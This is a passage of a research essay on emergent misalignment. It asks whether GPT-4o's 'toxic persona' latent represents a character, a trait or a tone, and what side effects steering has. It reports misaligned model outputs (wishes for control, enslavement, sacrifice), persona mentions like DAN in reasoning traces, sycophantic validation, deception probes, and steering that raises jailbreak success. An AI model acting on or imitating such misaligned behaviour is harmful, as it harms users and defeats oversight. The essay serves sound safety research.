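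A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the latent is active mainly on persona jailbreaks. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a persona jailbreak, and the latent's activation exceeds a threshold on 90% of those and 5% of ordinary prompts. Fewer than 2% of the prompts above the threshold will then be persona jailbreaks. The label would describe the prompts that activate the latent most reliably, even though most prompts above the threshold would be ordinary ones.

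### Labels for what a latent does

The steered answers and output tokens matter because a latent's effect can differ from what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active on text about business and competition but pushes the model towards words about war. The inputs and outputs together suggest that the latent concerns trade wars and bidding wars, which neither reveals alone.

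They tested how well labels predict such effects. A judge model saw one label and three sets of text, one produced by steering with the labelled latent and the others by steering with two random latents, and had to pick the set that matched the label. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts and about 57% with labels based on the latent's nearest output tokens, compared with 33% by chance. Labels that used both kinds of evidence generally did best at predicting both what activates a latent and what it does, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to look at both.

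Their steered answers are villainous, but the search selected for such answers, so any latent on the final list would have produced something similar. Asked which historical events it would change, the steered model proposed enslaving and killing more of North America's native population for profit. Asked to design a religion, it proposed control over followers and ritual sacrifice. These answers are better evidence for the word "toxic" than for choosing this label over those of the other nine latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test could easily be adapted to compare the labels. A judge would get answers steered with each of the ten latents, along with the ten labels in random order, and try to match them. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

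Wang and colleagues found the nearest output tokens by comparing the latent's decoder vector with the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token. The SAE sits at the middle layer of GPT-4o, so this comparison skips the later layers, which do about half of the model's computation. The seven tokens listed for latent #10 are "/car", "allot", "killing", "attackers", "executions", "assault" and "freeing". Four of them concern violence, which fits a villain but is not the same as the "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships" in the longer version of the label.

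This evidence is uneven across the other latents. Tokens such as "fake" and "pretend" fit the label for #31, "sarcasm/satire". But the tokens for #89, labelled "sarcastic advice", include "align", "mission", "compose" and "cycles", which have nothing to do with the label. If violent tokens count in favour of the label for #10, these mismatched tokens should count against the label for #89.

### Labelling with the answer in mind

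Wang and colleagues labelled the latents after steering with them. This kept the labels from influencing the search, but it also meant the researchers knew what to look for when they chose the labels. Someone who knows that a latent makes GPT-4o act like a villain may see villainy in a sardonic passage about Texas that another reader would take as satire.

The researchers don't seem to have forced the persona idea onto every result. They gave two other latents that also steer towards misalignment the bland labels "misc. fiction/narration" (#401) and "first person narrative" (#573). The jailbreak test could also have counted against that idea, since latent #10 might have been equally active on all jailbreaks.

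A blind test would still be better. Researchers could mix the texts for #10 with texts for 20 latents that have no effect on misalignment, and give them to labellers who don't know what the study is about. They could then score the labels on a demanding set of passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a suitable design for GPT-2. It draws activating passages from all four quarters of a latent's range of activity, and some of its non-activating passages activate a different latent with a similar decoder vector.

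For #10, these harder counterexamples would be passages that activate one of the sarcasm latents but not #10. A label such as "offensive talk" might distinguish the passages that activate #10 well from random web pages but poorly from these counterexamples. The researchers could also score several rival labels, including "toxic persona" and "cruelty treated as a joke", on the same passages to see which best predicts the latent's activity.

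### Do labels predict what steering will do?

The strongest defence of labels comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The researchers took the 200 latents whose activity rose most after bad fine-tuning, got labels for them from Neuronpedia or GPT-5 mini, and used those labels to choose which latents to steer with. For comparison, they also steered with 50 random latents per model from the same 200.

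For each latent, they recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers within Wang and colleagues' 10% limit on incoherence:

| Model | Chosen by label, average | Random, average | Chosen latents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% | 5 of 25 |

The averages for the chosen latents look small because most of them had little or no effect. Each rate comes from 240 answers, so an average of 0.06% means one misaligned answer for every seven random latents. The gap between the groups is far too large to be chance. Increased activity after bad fine-tuning cannot explain it either, because the random latents had also become more active. Labels written from activating texts evidently contain information about what a latent does to the output, even though they were written without any steering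 results.

The comparison slightly favours the chosen latents. The researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising ones, which made a high maximum more likely. They also prioritised latents that had risen in several of the fine-tuned models, a criterion unrelated to labels. They call the selection subjective. None of this seems large enough to explain rates that differ by a factor of 16 or more.

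A sinister label is still a poor guide to what any single latent does. Only 25 of the 126 latents chosen for such labels (about 20%) produced misalignment, counting those from Gemma 3 27B, which has no random group. A developer who blocked every latent with a worrying label would mostly block latents that don't produce misalignment.

Latent #10 has already passed the steering test, so its label doesn't need to predict that result. For #10, the comparison mainly makes it more plausible that a latent which causes misalignment will also be active on sinister texts, and that the match between these two properties in GPT-4o is not a coincidence. It supports the word "persona" less strongly, because the researchers also chose latents for their tone or subject.

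## A character, a trait or a tone: rival readings of the same latents

Even if latent #10 is a real unit of GPT-4o and its label fits the texts that activate it, it could represent a trait (malice), a tone (mockery) or a genre (crime fiction) rather than a character. It may also be one symptom of a broader change, in which bad fine-tuning simply weakens the effects of the model's earlier training.

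Texts that separate these things would help to tell the readings apart:

| Text | Character (villain) | Trait (malice) | Tone (mockery) | Genre (crime fiction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gangster in a novel chats politely about the weather | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| The detective in the same novel comforts a witness | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A court report describes a kind man's one act of cruelty | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
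| A critic makes fun of a bad film | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The general loosening explanation makes no particular prediction for these texts, though it does predict that harmless but unusual fine-tuning would also make a model misbehave. Wang and colleagues report no comparison like the one in the table, so the evidence on latent #10 is mostly indirect.

### Ten latents, one of them a character

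Only one of the ten GPT-4o latents that steer misalignment most strongly has a label that names a character:

| Latent | Label | Texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
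| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Misc. fiction/narration | Texts of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays things down |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | First person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person |

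Six of the labels concern sarcasm or something close to it, and three concern fiction or narration. Many of the ten latents track something shared across a long stretch of text, and Wang and colleagues liken these to "context" features. Tone and genre are often shared in this way. A character can be too, if the same person speaks throughout, but in a dialogue the speaker changes every few lines. If a villain and a nurse take turns speaking, a latent for the villain should therefore be more active during the villain's lines, while a latent for the genre should stay active throughout. Plotting #10's activity over such a scene would be an easy way to test whether it tracks a character or the genre.

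Wang and colleagues call #89, #31 and #55 "sarcastic persona" latents because in chat logs all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. Their published examples are more mixed. In one example for #89, the user has set up a game in which the model gives the opposite of the right answer, and the model explains that a bad password is easy to guess. In one for #55, a user asks in German about fast propeller planes and answers a poor suggestion with a sarcastic "bravo", while the assistant stays polite.

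The narration latents are even harder to interpret as representing villains. First-person prose isn't malicious, but steering GPT-4o towards it produces misaligned answers. One explanation is that steering moves the model from its role as an assistant into a story, where a character asked about ruling the world is likely to say something dramatic.

Steering in Gemma 2 9B also points to more than one character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that the three strongest latents produced three kinds of bad answer to the same prompt: a megalomaniac's declaration, rigid moral rules about gender, and a call for collective mobilization. It also found that most of the latents that cause misalignment involve the pursuit of power and control, which resembles a trait that several characters could share.

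### A "provocative" latent

In December 2025, OpenAI's interpretability team published a result that fits the tone reading better than the character reading. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) estimate each latent's contribution to an answer instead of ranking latents by how much their activity rises. Unlike model diffing, their method needs only one model.

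Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d a latent's decoder vector. Let L be the model's loss on a given answer, which is low when the answer is probable. If the latent helped to produce the answer, then resetting the activation along d to its average should raise the loss. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate it from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which L changes as the activation changes:

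δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose that g · d is −0.5 for some latent and that the activation lies 2 units above average along d. Then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 1. If L is the total loss over the answer, the answer would become about 2.7 times less probable. A second latent might have a gradient of −2 but sit exactly at its average. Steering with it would have a larger effect per unit, but its δ is zero because it contributed nothing to this answer. The formula therefore estimates how much a latent contributed to a given answer, whereas steering shows what effects the latent could have. Because δ is a first-order estimate, it can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between a and ā.

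The researchers averaged δ over the tokens of the prompt and then compared a bad answer with a good one to the same prompt. Since the prompt is the same, so are its activations, and the comparison reduces to

δ(bad) − δ(good) = −((g − g′) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where g′ is the gradient for the good answer. A latent scores highly if it is unusually strong while the model reads the prompt and if it favours the bad answer over the good one. The formula uses the whole activation's projection on d and skips the SAE's encoder, so a direction still counts when feature absorption has left its own latent inactive.

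They applied this to two models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and was broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. For each model, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring latents and used GPT-5 as the judge. On average, these latents had a larger effect than the 100 with the largest differences in activity.

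The same latent came top for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It also had the strongest steering effect on a separate, well-behaved model, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since a relative increase on a rate near zero would be tiny. The output tokens nearest to its decoder vector include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly" and "evil". GPT-5 described the web texts that activate it most as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, and the steered answers as provocative and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

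A villain persona would not obviously explain both effects, because a character who wants to rule the world has no special reason to tell users that their beliefs are right. An overheated tone could produce both by turning a question about power into a rant and a user's complaint into a righteous cause. But that tone could also belong to a character, such as a demagogue, or to a genre, such as political commentary, so the published evidence on this latent leaves several readings open.

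The post does not name either model, and says only that the researchers typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. It also does not give the rank of the toxic persona latent. The latents have new numbers, so the one now called #10, whose nearest token is "pathetic", may not be the old #10.

If the first model was a version of GPT-4o with the same SAE, the toxic persona latent was probably among the 100 with the largest differences in activity, and the provocative latent ranked above it. It would then be surprising that none of Wang and colleagues' ten labels matches the provocative latent. Its activity might have risen too little to put it among the first 1,000 latents in their search, or it might have scored lower under their judge and steering strengths. If the SAE was different, the two rankings are not comparable. OpenAI could resolve this by stating which model and SAE it used.

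### A default lost as well as a villain gained

Latent #-1, whose restoration cut misalignment below 1% in OpenAI's misaligned copies, suggests that emergent misalignment involves losing something as well as gaining it. OpenAI gives several reasons for calling it the "assistant persona" latent:

- In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent is as active there.
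- It is slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system message and on "you" in the user's message.
- When the model answers the same questions as an assistant and as a user, it ranks ninth among the latents that are more active in the assistant's answers.
- Steering towards it gives clear, neutral, practical advice. Steering away from it gives whimsical and abstract answers.

The web texts that activate this latent most are instructional and consumer-oriented, and OpenAI's list of latents labels it "explanatory content". So the latent has one label that names a genre and another that names a character. Its activity on "you" and "ChatGPT" favours the character, since neither word explains anything. Its activity on the opening marker is less informative, because GPT-4o almost always writes explanatory prose after that marker.

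Most of the other re-aligning latents concern answers and advice. Two respond to the answers in question-and-answer texts, and four respond to advice, one each for directive, planning, lifestyle and supportive advice. The rest are the latent for sad news, one for quotes in official announcements and one for formal documents. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one, and suggests testing this with harmless personas.

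This helps to explain why latents for fiction and sarcasm can make GPT-4o misaligned. If its good behaviour is tied to the role of a practical adviser, anything that pulls it out of that role weakens the behaviour. But losing the role cannot fully explain the misalignment, and something else must produce the malice. Turning the re-aligning latents down in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, and steering a model away from #-1 makes it whimsical, which is different from expressing a wish to enslave people.

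### The case for a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general theory that supports the persona reading. It proposes that the Assistant is one of the many characters a model learns to simulate during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines this character. If so, bad fine-tuning would shift the model towards a different character.

Some of the best evidence that these latents represent characters comes from models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Before this training, the model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its chains of thought. A version without safety training that was rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy persona". Other misaligned models mentioned "AntiGPT", an "edgy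 persona" and "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak). Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned a persona other than ChatGPT on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

This is more striking after reinforcement learning than it would be after ordinary fine-tuning, because the models received only a score for each answer and no examples of how a bad assistant talks. The personas must therefore have come from what the models had already learned. But the models mentioned such personas only some of the time, and a model can mention a persona without that persona controlling its behavior. AntiGPT and DAN are also stock figures from jailbreak prompts, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar kind of text. Wang and colleagues report no measurements of a toxic persona latent in o3-mini, so the link between these chains of thought and latent #10 in GPT-4o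 is inferred by analogy.

The latent activates more strongly on jailbreaks that describe a character than on other jailbreaks. This is more direct evidence that it represents a character, though a latent for role-play in general could show the same pattern.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on explicit characters. This produced stronger misalignment than training on incorrect answers, and the misalignment carried over better to new settings, while general abilities stayed largely intact. Prompts that matched the trained character could also bring it out later. The study therefore shows that a trained character is sufficient for broad misalignment. It provides weaker evidence that training on bad advice causes misalignment by creating such a character, because its internal evidence is correlational, a limitation stated in the paper.

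### When every character gets worse

Fine-tuning might instead damage the model's ability to play any character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this by having models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. It compared four models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code, and after fine-tuning on secure code. Each version answered 30 questions ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

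Training on insecure code pushed the answers to the extremes. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. The characters' answers also became less consistent across repetitions. Costa and Vicente's measure of this stability fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Every version of GPT-4o answered all 300 questions in a simple lookup task correctly, so the model had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions.

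They also examined activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 characters. To count how many directions the characters vary along, they used the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If four directions have variances of 1 each, PR is 16/4 = 4. If the variances are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is the same but PR falls to about 1.2. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave PR unchanged, because it changes none of the variances. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure code than before fine-tuning, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point.

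Moral profiles also count against the idea that the models trained on insecure code simply switch to playing a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness, when they answered as themselves. Costa and Vicente conclude that the toxic persona latent could reflect either a dark character that the model has selected or a failure to keep its characters coherent.

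Training on secure code caused most of the loss of consistency, however, so much of the effect is not specific to bad data. Both kinds of training also lowered Qwen3-235B's coherence score, from 99 out of 100 to 46 for secure code and 51 for insecure code. The secure version was less coherent but still kept more directions, so incoherence alone does not explain the difference, though each version comes from a single training run.

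Steering also limits what collapse can explain. Adding #10's decoder vector to every activation at a layer shifts them all by the same amount, and this is enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. The shift may well disturb how later layers tell characters apart, but the model can become misaligned without fine-tuning having damaged those layers first.

### Spread through neighbouring directions

Another family of explanations does not involve characters. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) start from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* summarizes their account as saying that training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones. For example, if the directions for careless advice and threats have a cosine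 similarity of 0.3, training that moves the model 2 units along the first also moves it 0.6 units along the second, whether or not a character links them.

Features might lie close together because the same characters display them, so the geometric explanation is compatible with the persona reading. Distinguishing the two would require features that are close in direction but that no plausible character combines. If those features also rose together after fine-tuning, their closeness in direction would explain the rise better than a shared persona would.

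Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly against an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the activations of the original model, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil. The closer the prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A general switch to a villain, they reason, should affect all prompts alike. For comparison, they made the original models behave badly with an evil system message or with eight examples of evil answers, using a less selective set of prompts:

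| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | 27.7 |
| Evil system message | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | 17.5 |

The fine-tuned models show a consistent pattern, but the prompted ones do not. The average for the evil system message is only −0.08 because strong correlations in opposite directions largely cancel out. In Olmo, the system message produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the pattern alone does not rule out a persona. Li and colleagues also calculated the correlations from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

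Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single villain persona. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the insecure-code direction had a cosine of −0.04 with the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, adds some evidence that the starting model matters. Activations from before fine-tuning predicted 22% to 52% of the variance in alignment scores afterwards.

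These findings refute the idea that the model switches completely to one evil character in every situation. Wang and colleagues make the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens misaligned personas, and a partly strengthened persona could easily be most apparent on prompts that resemble the training data.

### Harmless but odd training

Perhaps any unusual fine-tuning weakens a model's good behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested this with two harmless datasets. One expressed unpopular tastes, and 5.88% of coherent answers from the Llama model trained on it counted as misaligned. The other had 200 correct answers to ordinary questions, each mentioning excrement in some form, such as manure or a medical stool sample. After training on it, 47 of 1,039 coherent answers (4.52%) were misaligned. An earlier study that trained on deliberately insecure code found a rate of 4.01%.

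A misalignment rate of about 5% in a small model is therefore no evidence of a villain persona, or even of harmful training data. Gupta and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and present the figures as a baseline that stronger effects should exceed. Odd tastes and toilet humour may suggest an edgy character, as defenders of the persona reading could argue, but finding a suitable character for any dataset after the fact explains very little. Defenders would need to predict which harmless datasets will cause misalignment.

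There is good evidence that loosened safety training is not the main cause in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. Bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to a degree similar to the ordinary version, whereas harmless human-written data mostly amplified its existing narrow faults. If bad advice worked only by wearing away safety training, it should have had little effect on this version.

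Human-written data hardly activated latent #10 in the ordinary GPT-4o, but training on that data still led to some odd answers, such as advice to urinate on one's own lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. Both incoherence and misalignment fell when GPT-4o first made minimal edits to the training texts to bring them closer to its own style. Unfamiliar text thus seems to loosen the model's behaviour separately from whatever #10 does. Training GPT-4o on the unpopular tastes would be a good further check, because it would show whether #10 stays inactive when the data is odd in content as well as in style.

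### What a negative control looks like

A negative control is a case that shares the surface features of the target but lacks the thing itself, so a good detector should stay quiet. Gupta and colleagues built such controls for two linear probes, simple classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect deception from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. In every control, the model says something false or repeats a lie without trying to fool anyone:

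- It completes a fact sarcastically, or plays a game called "wrong answers only".
- It speaks as an alien or a medieval peasant who does not know better.
- It recites a lie as an actor in rehearsal, paraphrases it, or translates it into Spanish.

Both probes wrongly flagged deception in 87% to 100% of the cases of sarcasm, wrong answers and recital. Their false alarm rates were below 36% on the alien, paraphrase and translation. On the medieval peasant, the rate was 96% for one probe and 4% for the other. These results cover only two probes on one model, but they show how a detector can do well on its original test and still respond to role-play or falsehood instead of deceit.

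Latent #10 needs controls of the same kind, and two of these cases could be adapted almost unchanged. GPT-4o would either perform a villain's speech as an actor or translate it into Spanish. Both tasks involve the same menace and subject, but GPT-4o takes on the character only in the performance. If #10 were much more active during the performance, that would favour the character reading. Having GPT-4o perform a harmless role in the same way would show whether the character had to be a villain. If #10 were equally active during the translation, a tone or a topic would be the better description.

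## What else steering changes: off-target effects

Steering with latent #10, the toxic persona latent, makes GPT-4o misaligned. However, Wang and colleagues steered by adding a large vector to every token's activation, which can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the latent's label. These off-target effects could account for part of the misalignment. They are also a drawback for developers who want to use steering as a remedy.

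### How a push spreads

The simplest cause is overlap between directions. If a steering vector of length s has a cosine similarity of c with some other direction, adding it also moves the activation s × c units along that direction. Suppose a typical activation has a length of 100, so a steering strength of 0.4 means adding a vector of length 40. If that vector has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the refusal direction, it moves the activation 4 units away from refusal. If harmful and harmless requests usually differ by 8 units along this direction, that is half the distance from refusing to complying. The model would then answer more harmful requests even if the latent had nothing to do with refusing.

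Strong steering can also push activations outside their usual range. Li and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that steering disrupts the distribution of activations the model had after pre-training, which harms its fluency and general abilities. The later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and training did little to determine how they process others.

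A model loses coherence if it is steered strongly enough. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at many strengths. As the strength increased, the target behaviour typically rose, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. On average, the steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. The average for steered answers includes some extreme strengths, so a carefully chosen strength would do less damage.

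Bas and Novak also found that steering works less well for whole characters than for traits. Steering scored 91 for personality traits, slightly better than prompting the same model, but only 51 for public figures such as Marie Curie, where prompting scored 89. They explain that a vector can amplify a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge a particular person would have. Latent #10 steers strongly, which makes it look more like a trait, but it could still be a character, because a stock villain needs very little specialist knowledge.

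### The specificity ratio

One way to measure how selective a steering vector is would be to compare its intended effect with its largest side effect:

specificity ratio = |effect on the named behaviour| / largest |effect on any other behaviour|

Suppose a "sarcasm" vector raises sarcasm by 30 points, factual errors by 12 and refusals by 5. The ratio of its target effect to its largest off-target effect is 30/12 = 2.5. A ratio below 1 means that some other behaviour changed more than the target behaviour.

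The ratio only makes sense if the effects are in comparable units. It also depends on how many behaviours the researchers measure, because measuring another can lower the ratio but never raise it. OpenAI's "provocative" latent has effects of 53 on misalignment and 40 on undesirable validation. If misalignment is the target and these are the only two measurements, the ratio is about 1.3.

The ratio is harder to apply to a persona. We expect a villain to lie, threaten people and recommend crimes, so a rise in all three would support the label "toxic persona". Side effects that a villain has no particular reason to show, such as worse arithmetic or a tendency to switch languages, would count against it.

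### The behaviour profile of latent #10

Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately, producing what they call a misalignment profile, but they did not calculate specificity ratios. In these profiles, latent #10 raises illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while latent #31, the sarcasm/satire latent, raises factual errors.

The two latents have different profiles, which is good evidence against general damage as the main explanation. If strong steering in any direction simply damaged the model, the profiles should be similar. However, the profiles cover only kinds of misbehaviour, so they would not show changes in arithmetic or politeness, for example.

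In Wang and colleagues' experiment on cheating in coding tasks, steering with #10 made GPT-4o invent more facts when asked about events after its training data ends. This result is harder to interpret because they also report that hallucination rises with any amount of fine-tuning, even on harmless data. The measure may therefore be sensitive to any disturbance, in which case the rise under #10 has little to do with villainy. Steering with random vectors of the same length would be an easy way to test this.

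None of the misaligned copies of GPT-4o has a profile that matches that of any single latent, so steering with one latent imperfectly reproduces the effects of fine-tuning. Copies trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control or violate privacy, while copies trained on bad advice more often give users harmful advice.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) imitates fine-tuning more completely. Its steering vectors are the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's, so they do not depend on an SAE's dictionary. Steering with these vectors also caused broad misalignment in unrelated areas, but the harmful answers were more actionable than those from fine-tuned models. So even a vector taken directly from the fine-tuning shift can have effects that fine-tuning does not.

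### Five trait vectors, none of them specific

The most direct test of specificity comes from Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap built steering vectors for five traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on SAE latents to distinguish prompts that call for the trait from prompts that discourage it, then multiplied the probe's weights by the latents' decoder vectors to get the steering vector.

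The model then worked through 50 tasks under 36 conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. It could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation. The ratios follow from the published effects at one common steering strength:

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest other effect | Specificity ratio |
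|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 (tool use) | 0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 (autonomy) | 0.91 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 (tool use) | 0.69 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 (autonomy) | 0.40 |
| Risk-taking | +0.40 | +1.29 (autonomy) | 0.31 |

None of the ratios is above 1, and two of the vectors moved their target trait in the wrong direction. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect a single disposition, which is whether the model acts independently or consults the user.

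The measures are crude, however. An agent counts as autonomous if it never asks the user anything and as deferential if it asks at least once, so one score determines the other. Treating them as a single measure would leave all five ratios unchanged. More seriously, a run with no tool calls counts as autonomous. With the risk-taking vector, 70% of runs had no tool calls in the results Yap highlights, compared with 38% without steering. Much of the apparent gain in autonomy may be inactivity. If we ignore autonomy and deference when looking for side effects, the tool-use vector's ratio rises to 0.62/0.45, or about 1.4.

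The vectors also differ in ways that the five scores don't capture. The autonomy and tool-use vectors both made the agent more active. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the agent's tool calls ran code, up from none. With the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

Overlap between the vectors does not seem to explain their similar effects, because no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. Most of them act at different layers, which makes the cosines hard to compare, but quite different vectors could plausibly produce the same behaviour. If so, showing that two steering vectors are nearly perpendicular does not show that their effects are separate.

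Yap's comparison of two probes shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee useful control. The probes for risk-taking and tool use used the same SAE at the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792. Yet only the tool-use vector could steer the agent towards taking more actions on its own. The risk-taking vector made it ask for help less without making it do more. Yap calls the risk-taking direction causally inert, which is too strong because the vector suppresses so much activity.

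Steering towards autonomy worked fairly well when applied only to the prompt, but had no detectable effect when applied only to the answer. This may be partly because Qwen combines attention with another way of carrying information forward. Wang and colleagues steered at all tokens, so some of the effect of #10 could come from changing how GPT-4o processes the question. Steering on the prompt and the answer separately would test this.

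These results apply only partly to latent #10. Yap's vectors came from probes and concerned agentic traits such as persistence, not malice or villainy. The failed probe is a weak objection to latent #10, because Wang and colleagues selected that latent for its steering effect. The low ratios are more relevant, because their search favored a high misalignment score and did not penalize side effects.

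### Evidence for more selective steering

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much more selective effects for ordinary personality traits. They made vectors for ten traits, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, by comparing a model's activations under prompts that encourage a trait with those under prompts that suppress it. Language-model judges scored each trait from 0 to 100.

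The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine similarity of 0.60, so this pair is a fairly demanding test. Steering towards "nervous" raised that trait from 13.0 to 96.8, a change of 83.8 points. It also raised carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, a change of 15.4 points. The ratio of the intended change to the off-target change is about 5.4.

That ratio is an upper limit, because Feng and colleagues report only one other trait in this experiment. "Calm" presumably changed much more than "careless", but it is the opposite of nervousness, so counting it as a side effect would be odd. In a second test, they kept the push towards "outgoing" fixed and varied the push towards "compassionate". Each extra unit of "compassionate" raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, a ratio of nearly 9.

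Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement with Yap. All of Yap's scores come from the same few actions, so a change in how often an agent asks for help affects several scores. Feng and colleagues used separate scales for each trait, but they looked for side effects in far fewer places. A fair test of the ten GPT-4o latents would steer with each one and score the answers on the same broad list of behaviours, including some unrelated to misalignment.

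### Are persona directions separate from refusal?

Weakening refusal could look like a change of character. A model that no longer refuses will help with a crime when a user asks, and a judge may rate that answer as malicious. But weaker refusal cannot explain all of #10's effects, because it would not obviously lead a model to express a wish for unlimited control over everyone's life.

Feng and colleagues found that steering had modest effects on refusal. Without steering, their Qwen2.5 7B model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a set of harmful prompts. Steering towards "inventive" raised this to 29.8%, and steering towards "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%.

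The effects can be much larger when users try to get around the model's rules. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models towards traits such as self-awareness and openness, then gave them harmful requests with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction correlated with its effect on attack success at between −0.92 and −0.95.

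But when Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the overlap with refusal from each vector, the average effect on attacks shrank by only about 15–25% in those five models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The overlap is a good warning sign but accounts for only a small part of the problem.

Li and Kasneci had more success by searching for the harmful part of a vector instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Their method learns a single direction to remove. It tries to restore the model's refusals while keeping the intended effect of steering and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. They tested it on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The average success rates of attacks were:

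| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
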